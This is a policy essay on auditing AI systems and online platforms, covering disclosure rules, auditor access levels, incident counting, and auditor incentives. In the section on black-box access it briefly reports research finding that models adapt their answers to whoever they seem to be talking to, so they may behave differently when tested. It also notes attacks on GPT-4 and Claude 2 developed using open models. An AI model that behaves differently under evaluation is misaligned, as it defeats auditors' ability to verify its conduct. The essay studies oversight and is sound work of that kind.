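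KPMG describes the change as a steady improvement, and it may be one, since platforms had a year to act on their auditors' recommendations. But the second round also included platforms that hadn't been audited before, and at least one company, X, had replaced an auditor that was more critical than most (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). When auditors set their own benchmarks, a rise in positive findings could come from better platforms, more lenient auditors or a different mix of companies. New York's published ratios have faults, but they come from the same formula each year.

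There are reasons to leave the duty broad. Solarova and colleagues warn that rigid standards might not fit different platforms or keep up with changes in their algorithms. A fixed list also leaves gaps, and under Local Law 144 an employer can publish excellent ratios for race and sex while its tool rejects nearly everyone over fifty. The European documents have been useful to officials too. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, describes how the Commission and national regulators searched a year's worth of them to identify the most prominent and recurrent risks.

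Parts of a broad duty can still be turned into precise tests. Solarova and colleagues propose using simulated users to check the Act's ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling. An auditor could create pairs of teenage accounts, have one of each pair watch football videos for a week, and compare the advertisements. The criterion might be that the share of advertisements for sports goods is at most two percentage points higher on the football accounts. The company would have to prove that it meets this criterion, since it can supply as many test accounts as the auditor needs.

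The Commission could do the same for systemic risks, one harm at a time. It might begin by requiring every platform to report, using the same method, how many videos promoting disordered eating a new teenage account sees in its first hour. Platforms would report this for two years without a pass mark. The results would show what the better platforms already achieve, which a regulator needs to know before setting a pass mark. New York's law could have produced such evidence for hiring tools, but the city never collected the audits in one place. Platforms would keep the general duty to look for other harms, including those nobody yet knows how to measure.

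## What companies should disclose

Companies hold most of the information that regulators need to set realistic pass marks. Publishing all of it would help few people, because users, researchers, regulators and auditors need different things.

Users need a small amount of information when they have a decision to make. A parent choosing a homework assistant could use a single page that gives the assistant's error rate for children their child's age and explains what it does when a child mentions self-harm. Someone rejected by a hiring tool needs to know that the employer used one, which facts counted against them, and how to appeal.

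Researchers need definitions, sample sizes and data they can reanalyse, so they can compare companies and catch mistakes. Regulators need the same measures from every company on the same dates. They also need prompt notice of serious incidents, including details that would be dangerous to publish. Auditors need the underlying records, many of them confidential, to check the published numbers.

Outsiders can learn little about a modern AI system from its source code, because the system learns most of its behaviour from data. Even so, transparent algorithms were the most common proposal in *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (2023), a study of what people think about recommender systems. In March 2023, Twitter published much of its recommendation code without the trained models or users' data. A programmer could see that the system predicted replies and likes, but not how its choices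 affected readers. Milli and colleagues had to ask readers to find that out. A company can even let anyone download its trained model and still disclose nothing about its risk assessments or how people use the model, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out.

### What the product is optimised for

Feeds often rank posts by a weighted sum of predictions, such as how long the user will watch and whether they will comment, and the company chooses the weights. In *Better Feeds*, published in March 2025, the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) recommends that platforms disclose every source of data for the ranking and the weight on each value. KGI wrote its proposals with experts including Stray and Narayanan. The EU already requires some disclosure of this kind, but KGI found that only TikTok and Snap had said anything about which signals count most, and both named engagement.

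Weights are easy to misread because a prediction's effect on the ranking also depends on how much it varies across posts. Suppose a platform scores each post as 3 times the predicted minutes of viewing plus 50 times the predicted chance of a comment. If the standard deviation across posts is 2 minutes for predicted viewing and 0.02 for the chance of a comment, a typical difference in viewing moves the score by 6 points, while a typical difference in the chance of a comment moves it by 1, despite the larger weight. The platform could also switch from minutes to seconds, which would cut the published weight on viewing from 3 to 0.05 without changing the ranking.

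KGI proposes multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its signal before publication. The weight on viewing is then 6 in either unit, since 0.05 times 120 seconds is also 6. To protect trade secrets, the platform would publish the distribution of the weights and say only which quarter each one falls into. This seems a reasonable compromise, though a platform could still disguise its emphasis on viewing by splitting viewing into several overlapping predictions, each with a small weight.

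The targets a company sets for its staff show how a product is likely to change. A platform may track thousands of metrics, but it judges each product team on only a few, and pay can depend on them. KGI wants platforms to publish those targets, with a possible exception for any that would reveal an unreleased feature. An auditor would have to check them, because a company could easily publish one set of targets and manage its staff by another. If a chatbot team's only targets are daily users and length of conversation, there is some reason to doubt the company's statements about well-being.

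Platforms would also disclose how they measure long-term value to users, meaning what people want from the product on reflection. For the United States, KGI asks only for the method, because a broader requirement might violate the First Amendment. For other countries, it also asks for the measured harms to at-risk groups. Under the US version, an auditor could read a detailed description of a survey about regret without learning how many teenagers regret the time they spend on the platform.

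### Results, including bad ones

Companies should publish outcomes for each group of users as well as the average. KGI suggests separate figures for the heaviest users, such as the top 1%, who may have a very different experience from everyone else. Companies sometimes already have such results. Meta surveyed minors about hate speech, unwanted sexual advances and other bad experiences online, but the findings became public only when state attorneys general sued.

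KGI wants every platform to measure the effects of its product changes through a continuous series of holdout experiments, each lasting at least a year. The platform would keep the product unchanged for a representative group of users, give everyone else the year's changes, and publish how the two groups differed in satisfaction, well-being and how many people kept using the product. Changes meant to prevent immediate harm, such as a safeguard against suicide, could go to both groups. The platform wouldn't have to reveal what the other changes were. Meta and Twitter have published results from holdouts that ran for years, so the idea is practical for large companies.

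An auditor has to check these experiments because a company can neglect the frozen version. If it stops retraining the models that the held-out group relies on, that group's feeds will get worse and the new product will look good by comparison. Even a properly run holdout compares this year's product with last year's, so it can't show whether both are bad for people.

Incident counts need a denominator. If a chatbot has 100 confirmed incidents among 10 million users one year and 150 among 20 million the next, the count has risen by half even though the rate per user has fallen by a quarter. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that documented AI incidents are increasing, but much of the increase could come from wider use or more diligent reporting. The right denominator depends on the harm. Incidents involving cars can be counted per mile driven, while a count of people in crisis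 should probably be per user, because one person may have dozens of conversations about the same crisis.

### A change log

Stray and colleagues argue that metrics and algorithms alone aren't enough to understand a product change, because the company's motivation and the context are also relevant to values. Civil society groups have therefore asked platforms to keep public change logs.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that all 13 of the AI developers they scored already publish a change log for their main model. These logs mostly help programmers who build on the model. One that helped an auditor would give the aim, the evidence and the action for each major change. An entry for an imaginary video app might look like this:

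| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | From 2 March 2026, videos no longer play automatically between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. for users aged 13 to 17 |
| Aim | Fewer teenagers who regret how long they stayed on the app the night before |
| Evidence for | In a 12-week randomised experiment, regret fell from 31% to 27% (95% confidence interval for the fall: 2 to 6 points; 4,000 survey replies per group) |
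| Evidence against or unclear | Reported sleep rose by 2 minutes a night (interval: −1 to 5), so the benefit to sleep is unproven; teenagers who gave a false age were not in the experiment |
| Effect on the business | Teenagers' total viewing time fell by 3% |
| Action | Launched for all teenagers except a held-out 2%, who keep the old version for a year |
| Review | March 2027; the company will publish regret and sleep for both groups |

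An auditor could check each line of the log against the company's internal records and see whether the team wrote down its aim before it saw the results. The log should also list changes that the company launched despite bad results, or it will show only the favorable ones. In an entry for Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed, the evidence on well-being would have been visibly missing.

### Facts about the evaluation itself

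Readers also need to know how an evaluation was done before they can interpret its result. A chatbot that passes a safety test may have been tested by three specialists for a month or by one contractor for an afternoon. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard list of facts, in six groups, to publish with every evaluation. Evaluators would also justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations.

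The team checked 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models, written by developers and outside bodies, and 21 laws, standards and company policies. For each group, the table shows how many reports gave at least minimal information and how many of the laws, standards and policies required or recommended it.

| Facts to publish | Reports (of 20) | Laws, standards and policies (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
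| Who the auditors are: expertise and background | 12 | 11 |
| What they evaluated, and when the result expires | 20 | 15 |
| How they evaluated it | 20 | 13 |
| Access to the system, time, money and computing power | 7 | 2 |
| Integrity: how the company chose and paid the auditors | 3 | 8 |
| Review by others, and a way to correct mistakes | 18 | 16 |

Even these counts overstate how much the reports disclosed. The three reports with information on integrity mostly described contracts with test participants rather than with the auditors. Only four reports said whether anyone had reviewed the work before publication. None stated what would make its findings obsolete, such as substantial retraining of the model, although this information is essential for a product that changes every month.

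Staufer and colleagues scored what the reports disclosed, not the quality of the evaluations, so a poor evaluation could score well if the report disclosed its faults. They also concede that small auditors may not have time to write fuller reports. But an auditor could state in two sentences who paid them and how long the work took.

### How much companies disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index awards a developer one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses. In December 2025 the average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Developers did fairly well at disclosing their rules for users, but earned only 25% of the available points for data on usage and 29% for impact.

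Impact scores varied widely. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, scored 86%. Anthropic and Google scored 29% and OpenAI 14%, while Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek and xAI scored zero. These scores mostly reflect disclosure about reach, because six of the seven indicators cover which products, customers and governments use the model, and how many people do. Only the seventh covers an assessment of the model's benefits, so a developer could score 86% without disclosing any effect on anyone.

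The average fell from 58 in 2024, but the two years' scores are not directly comparable. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, made some of the others stricter and scored several companies for the first time. Half as many companies submitted their own reports, which tends to lower scores. Still, some of the decline reflects less disclosure. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training energy in 2024 but not in 2025.

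Developers may not know what happens to users. IBM and Writer say they lack information from their business customers about how people use their models. The Index can award a point to a developer that explains who has this information. When a model is part of a bank's chatbot or an employer's hiring tool, the bank or employer needs to publish the outcomes.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from more than 150 documents about 13 developers, most of whom are also in the Index. The public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. For instance, developers report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. The Partnership adds that recent laws increasingly rely on disclosures that are not made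 public.

### What current rules require

Four sets of rules show how much the required disclosures vary.

| Rules | What the public gets | Outcome data |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, for developers of the most advanced models | Safety plans, and a report with each new model | Rare, very serious incidents, reported to the state |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Little beyond a summary of training data, which the AI Act itself requires | Serious incidents, reported to the regulator |
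| US crash reporting for automated vehicles | Records of individual crashes, with some details removed | Yes, but without the miles driven |
| California's SB 243, for companion chatbots | Yearly counts of referrals to crisis services, from 2027 | No; the count records what the chatbot did |

California passed SB 53 in 2025, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the California law relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. But the law is aimed at catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. It would not cover a small harm spread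 across many people, such as a chatbot making a million teenagers slightly lonelier.

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but the code only encourages companies to consider making their documentation public. Companies that signed scored about 11 points higher on the Transparency Index than those that didn't. Wan and colleagues, one of whom helped write the code, say it was too new to have caused much of that difference.

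The crash rules produce the most useful public data. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use at the time or in the preceding 30 seconds. It publishes the records, so researchers can count injuries themselves. But it doesn't require companies to report mileage. Outsiders can calculate Waymo's crash rate because Waymo chooses to publish its miles. A competitor could comply fully while keeping its mileage secret, and outsiders couldn't tell whether its cars were safer than human drivers.

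SB 243 requires companion chatbot companies to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. This count would be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users were in crisis, if the crisis-detection software raised more false alarms or if the app became more popular. It also wouldn't show how many people got help. The state could learn more by also asking for the number of users, the software's error rates and a follow-up survey of people who agreed to take part.

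### Privacy and trade secrets

Removing names doesn't make personal data safe to publish. In 2006, AOL released about 20 million web searches with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters soon identified a woman from her searches. Chatbot conversations are often more revealing than searches. Companies can publish totals instead of the conversations themselves, and the Partnership notes that companies that host their own services can study usage without compromising privacy.

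Totals can still identify people when groups are small. If a school's homework assistant reports one self-harm alert among 13-year-olds who speak Polish at home, classmates may guess who it was. The company can combine age groups or several years of data, or leave out very small counts. These steps make harm to minorities harder to see, so the detailed figures should go to a regulator or auditor in confidence.

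Under tiered disclosure, the public sees summaries, approved researchers see more, and auditors see the underlying records. Buckley, Byrne and colleagues propose public registers based on this principle in *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*. Each system would have an entry with standard measures for its intended use, and each country's regulator would decide which results to make public.

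Tiers also help with trade secrets. One engineer in *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022), an interview study of people who build recommender systems, feared that after full disclosure "our competitors will know it and design ways to beat us". This is a fair argument against publishing an exact ranking formula but a much weaker one against publishing results, because a rival learns little about how to build a feed from the share of teenagers who regret using it. Companies also apply the argument inconsistently. Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason to withhold some information, yet both describe how they protect their models from theft.

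### Gaming and the penalty for candour

Disclosure can help people manipulate a system. If a platform reveals exactly how it detects clickbait, publishers will write headlines that just escape detection. Some participants in the study of opinions about recommender systems therefore wanted only independent auditors, bound by confidentiality, to see the algorithms. A platform can avoid much of the risk by publishing which kinds of content it tries to reduce and how common they still are, while keeping its detection rules private.

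Companies can also game the measures they publish. Buckley and colleagues suggest telling a company the goals and structure of a test but not its content. That protects tests of the system's outputs. To measure outcomes, the regulator can survey users itself, as regulators in Britain and Australia already do, without data from the platforms.

Finally, candid companies can look worse than silent ones. OpenAI's estimates of suicidal conversations led to headlines about ChatGPT, though people presumably have similar conversations with other chatbots. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could also make lawsuits more likely. Of the 13 developers in the Transparency Index, 12 published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch.

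Requiring every company to publish the same measure on the same day would remove much of the penalty for disclosing first. Companies would also need to use the same definitions, or one could report fewer incidents by defining "incident" more narrowly. Buckley and colleagues' proposal includes a catalogue that specifies how to calculate each measure and what data to use.

Even when companies define incidents the same way, their counts depend on how hard they look. Suppose two chatbots each have 500 serious incidents in a year. One company reviews conversations carefully and reports 300 of the incidents, while the other waits for complaints and reports 25, so its chatbot looks twelve times safer. An auditor could search a random sample of each company's conversations to estimate the share of incidents the company missed, though the sample would have to be large for very rare harms. Publishing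 those estimates beside the counts would show that the two chatbots had about the same number of incidents.

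## What auditors need access to

An auditor can search for incidents that a company missed only if the company lets the auditor see its users' conversations, and most outside auditors see far less than that. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) reports that publicly known voluntary outside audits of leading models had mostly relied on black-box access, which means the auditors could only send inputs to a system and see its outputs.

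How much access is enough depends on the question an auditor is trying to answer. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a homework assistant leaves pupils less able to work on their own. Seven kinds of access could help, but each leaves part of that question unanswered.

| Kind of access | A question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box queries | Does the assistant write the whole essay when someone asks for a hint? | How often real pupils ask |
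| Model internals | Do the model's internal states distinguish children from adults? | Whether this affects anyone's learning |
| Training and test records | Did the developer train it to win high ratings, whatever pupils learned? | How the finished product behaves |
| Usage logs | How many pupils paste in a question and copy out the answer? | What they would have learned without it |
| Experiment results | Do pupils with the assistant do worse on unaided tests than a randomly chosen group without it? | Any outcome the company didn't measure |
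| Internal documents | Did managers see a bad result and launch anyway? | Decisions nobody wrote down |
| Staff interviews | Why did the team stop testing unaided work? | Whatever staff forget or hold back |

Auditors can use black-box queries to show that the assistant hands over finished essays, but not whether anyone learned less, because no pupil takes part. They can't learn this from model internals either, since even a complete copy of the model contains no exam results. Of the seven, only the experiment shows what effect the assistant had.

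Documents are of little use to auditors without people to explain them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. Written questions are an easier substitute for interviews. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, sent OpenAI a checklist of questions when it tested GPT-5. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers increased METR's confidence that the test results weren't misleading.

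### How far black-box access goes

Cen and Alur compare access to a system's training data, its training procedure, its design without the weights (the numbers learned in training), and the finished model. Any of the first three could lead to many different models, so a fault found there may never appear in the product. Only the finished model provides direct evidence about what people will use. They liken black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to being able to inspect every part as well. Black-box tests expose few trade secrets and little personal data, and they also work on later models and competitors' models.

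Testing a sample of prompts can miss rare failures. Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 3,000 prompts, drawn at random from real use, and sees no dangerous replies. The true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. In a product with 10 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. An auditor with only black-box access is in a worse position, because they have to guess what users type instead of sampling real prompts.

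Access to a model's internals makes the search for failures more efficient, because software can calculate which changes to an input would make a failure more likely, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on trial and error. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working with open models, whose internals they could see. An auditor who can retrain the model slightly can also find out whether it still has dangerous abilities that its safeguards hide, which matters if customers will be able to retrain it too. An auditor who can test the parts of a product separately can tell whether a chatbot refuses a request because of the model or because of a filter in front of it. If the filter is responsible, customers who buy the model without one won't get that protection.

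Their example of proving that a fault is absent is less convincing. In it, an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's internal states whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. That would be stronger evidence than any number of sample conversations. But a good chatbot keeps track of what the user has just told it, so a classifier will usually succeed even if the chatbot doesn't pander.

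Training records can explain faults that querying a system can only reveal. Cen and Alur recount that, around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's News Feed gave reactions such as the angry face five times the weight of a "like". Facebook's data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public heard about it from a whistleblower in 2021. A black-box auditor might have noticed that the feed was full of angry posts, but an auditor who had seen the formula could have asked the company to justify the weighting.

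The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur call black-box access a minimum and accept that it can't reveal a developer's intentions or practices, while Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful. Black-box access suits criteria that specify both the inputs and the acceptable outputs, such as an impact ratio for a hiring tool or a limit on the advertisements shown to teenage test accounts. Casper's argument applies to claims that something never happens, to questions about why it happens, and to companies that might have tuned a product to pass a known test. Cen and Alur say that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice, but systems may behave differently when tested. Krywko reports research in which models adapted their answers to whoever they appeared to be talking to.

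Neither paper gives much guidance on measuring effects on users. Casper's team includes "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, data, deployment details and the results of internal evaluations. That could cover a company's experiments on its users, though the paper concentrates on tests of models. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, start with a system's effects on the world and work backwards, but the five audits they propose examine the causes: the system itself, its security, its deployment, its training design and the governance around it. This makes sense for catastrophes, the paper's subject, because they need to be prevented. But AI systems may already be making users lonelier or less skilled, and an auditor can measure such effects.

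### Four levels of assurance

More access takes more time and money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
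| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | Most of what the company says | Now |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; decision records; staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company isn't deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
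| 3, high | Several years | Full internals and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and nobody has staged an elaborate fraud | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

After three weeks at level 1, an auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An auditor at level 2 could say that the company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and that staff followed the release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Their dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment, and they describe level 4 as infeasible for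 now. They very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

The lower levels are vulnerable to what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an audit's conclusions are true of what was examined but not of the company as a whole. An auditor might correctly find that a company's public chatbot is well controlled but miss that the company sells a version with weaker safeguards to the maker of a companion app. Under the paper's proposal, if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors would draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

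### Deep access with most of the evidence redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), one of the deepest audits so far, shows how little of what an auditor sees may reach the public. It examines whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which has nothing to do with users, but an audit of users' well-being could run into the same difficulty.

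METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company supplied desks and equipment. This comes close to level 2 in time and access, but it covered only one question.

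METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

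Readers can still conclude a fair amount from the public version. METR says it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, so this version gives its real opinion. It also includes some of the numbers. On one index of test scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. All of these are above 1, so some acceleration looks likely on the public evidence alone. The figure of two depends much more on METR's judgement of material that readers can't see. METR says much of that material had several plausible interpretations, so it would be worth finding out whether a second team with the same access would settle on another number.

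Bot Mutiny reports that partway through the audit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe. Readers know this only because METR disclosed it, and auditors should routinely list the checks they couldn't make.

The number of redactions is a poor guide to an audit's quality. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* with no redactions, but they had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed publication. A reader who judged the two documents by their redactions would trust the wrong one. This supports one of Casper and colleagues' main conclusions, that readers need to know what access the auditor had to interpret an audit properly.

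Deep access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, the public version of the risk report said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

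Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Those reasons for redaction apply more to methods than to results. A contract for an audit of outcomes could therefore let the company redact how it trains its models, but not the size of an effect, its confidence interval or the groups it applies to.

### An equivalent for effects on users

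Brundage and colleagues designed their levels for safety and security. They include addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm among the risks to audit, but the access they list at each level is mostly to models, computing hardware and company decisions. A scheme for users' outcomes could keep the principle that each level removes something the auditor takes on trust. It might look like this:

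| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks | Test accounts; the company's written summary of its experiments and surveys | That the summary includes the bad results |
| 2 | Months | A list of every experiment, including abandoned ones; anonymised data from a random sample of them; usage by age group; staff interviews | That the company measured the right outcomes |
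| 3 | A year or more | The power to add survey questions, choose whom to survey and require a held-out group | That the records and the random assignment are genuine |
| 4 | Continuous | Control of the random assignment; school or health records, with users' consent; a second team | That people who refuse to take part are like those who agree |

The full list of experiments at level 2 would stop a company from showing the auditor only those that came out well by chance. The underlying data matter too. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it found that an internal survey about the use of a model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and how it framed its questions. An auditor who sees only the headline result of a well-being survey can't make that kind of criticism.

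The first two levels look achievable now at any company that keeps good records of its experiments. Level 3 would need a law or an unusually willing company, and it can't be rushed. An auditor with a month of unrestricted access to a company that has never measured loneliness will learn almost nothing about it, because the evidence doesn't exist yet.

### Studying conversations without exposing users

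Usage logs are the hardest records to share because they are so personal, but auditors rarely need to know who said what. A company can run the analysis on its own servers and release only totals. Anthropic described a more flexible system, Clio, in 2024. A model summarises each conversation without identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions only of groups above a minimum size. This can reveal uses that nobody had thought to count, but the minimum size may hide harms that affect very few people.

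Casper and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which auditors develop tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit them to run on the real ones. An auditor could write a program to count conversations in which pupils mention skipping school to keep chatting, try it on invented conversations, and receive only the count from the real logs. The auditor would still need some assurance that the company ran the program on all the logs. Secure hardware may eventually provide this assurance while hiding each side's material from the other. Brundage and colleagues report a trial of this approach with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that weren't in public use.

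A company can also protect people in small groups by adding random noise to each total, a method known as differential privacy. If the noise has a standard deviation of 14, a count of 1,500 is still accurate to about 1%, but a count of 12 is worthless. The company also has to limit the number of questions, because if each answer had fresh noise, an auditor could ask the same question 100 times and average the results to cut the noise to 1.4.

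Somebody still has to read a sample of conversations to find out how often the software mislabels them. Clinicians bound by confidentiality could read them on the company's premises, with names removed. Users could also volunteer their conversations, though the people with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. To let the auditor compare conversations with users' sleep or exam results, the company would have to link consenting users' logs to surveys or outside records and share the linked data without names.

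### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

The EU has gone further than most governments in giving outsiders a legal right to data. Cen and Alur point out that the Digital Services Act lets researchers look for problems that regulators may not have considered. Its provisions for researchers apply only to the largest online platforms and search engines. Researchers who meet certain conditions can get public data from the platform, such as posts and view counts. Vetted researchers can also request non-public data through a national regulator if they are studying systemic risks in the EU or the measures meant to reduce them.

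The vetting covers researchers' independence from commercial interests, their funding and their ability to protect the data. A platform has 15 days to ask for changes to a request, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets, and it must suggest an alternative. One example of what researchers might request, according to the European Commission's detailed rules, is the results of A/B tests, in which a company randomly shows users different versions of a product. For a feed, access to these results is close to level 2 of the scheme above.

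The route to public data has led to disputes. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain this data. That December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. The route to non-public data opened only at the end of October 2025, so a year-long study begun immediately would barely be finished.

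Researchers can also only request data that a platform already holds. They can ask for the results of a past experiment, but they can't require the platform to run a new one or to survey its users about their sleep. If a platform has never measured its effect on well-being, it has no data on that effect to share.

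## Who audits, who pays and what happens to the findings

An auditor with excellent access can still write a misleading report if an honest one would hurt its own business. In most kinds of audit, the audited company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. The Digital Services Act follows this pattern, which allowed X to replace an auditor that was more critical than most.

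Suppose an audit firm earns $500,000 a year from a chatbot company, expects to keep the contract for five more years, and finds a serious fault. If reporting the fault raises the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, the firm loses $1 million on average by reporting it. If a hidden fault has a 5% chance of coming to light and costing the firm $5 million in lawsuits and lost clients, the average loss from hiding it is only $250,000, so a firm that cared only about money would hide it.

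Auditors paid by the companies they audit can favor those companies without being corrupt. They can agree to a narrower scope or soften a sentence, and companies that shop around will tend to find the lenient firms. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

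Reputation, the safeguard people usually cite, may not be enough to keep AI auditors honest. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed because it had approved Enron's books, as an example of how much auditors depend on their reputations. Enron's bankruptcy exposed that bad audit, but no comparable event would expose an audit that missed a small rise in loneliness among a chatbot's users. Duflo and colleagues also point out that, without oversight, reputation hasn't kept American auditing reliably honest, even in markets with only a few large firms.

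### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit an audit every year. Auditors visit each plant three times a year to measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases.

The system had strong formal safeguards. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. They could audit at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors presumably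 skipped some measurements.

Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. The regulator approved the changes and was part of the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to a four-part reform for two years, while the other 240 kept the old system.

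1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
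4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants audited under the old system, without telling the auditors or the regulator. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

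| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that were just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings for airborne particles that were just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

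Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported violations more often at plants in the reformed system, so the improvement can't be due only to better firms joining the scheme. This is encouraging for anyone designing an audit regime, because it is easier to change auditors' incentives than their character.

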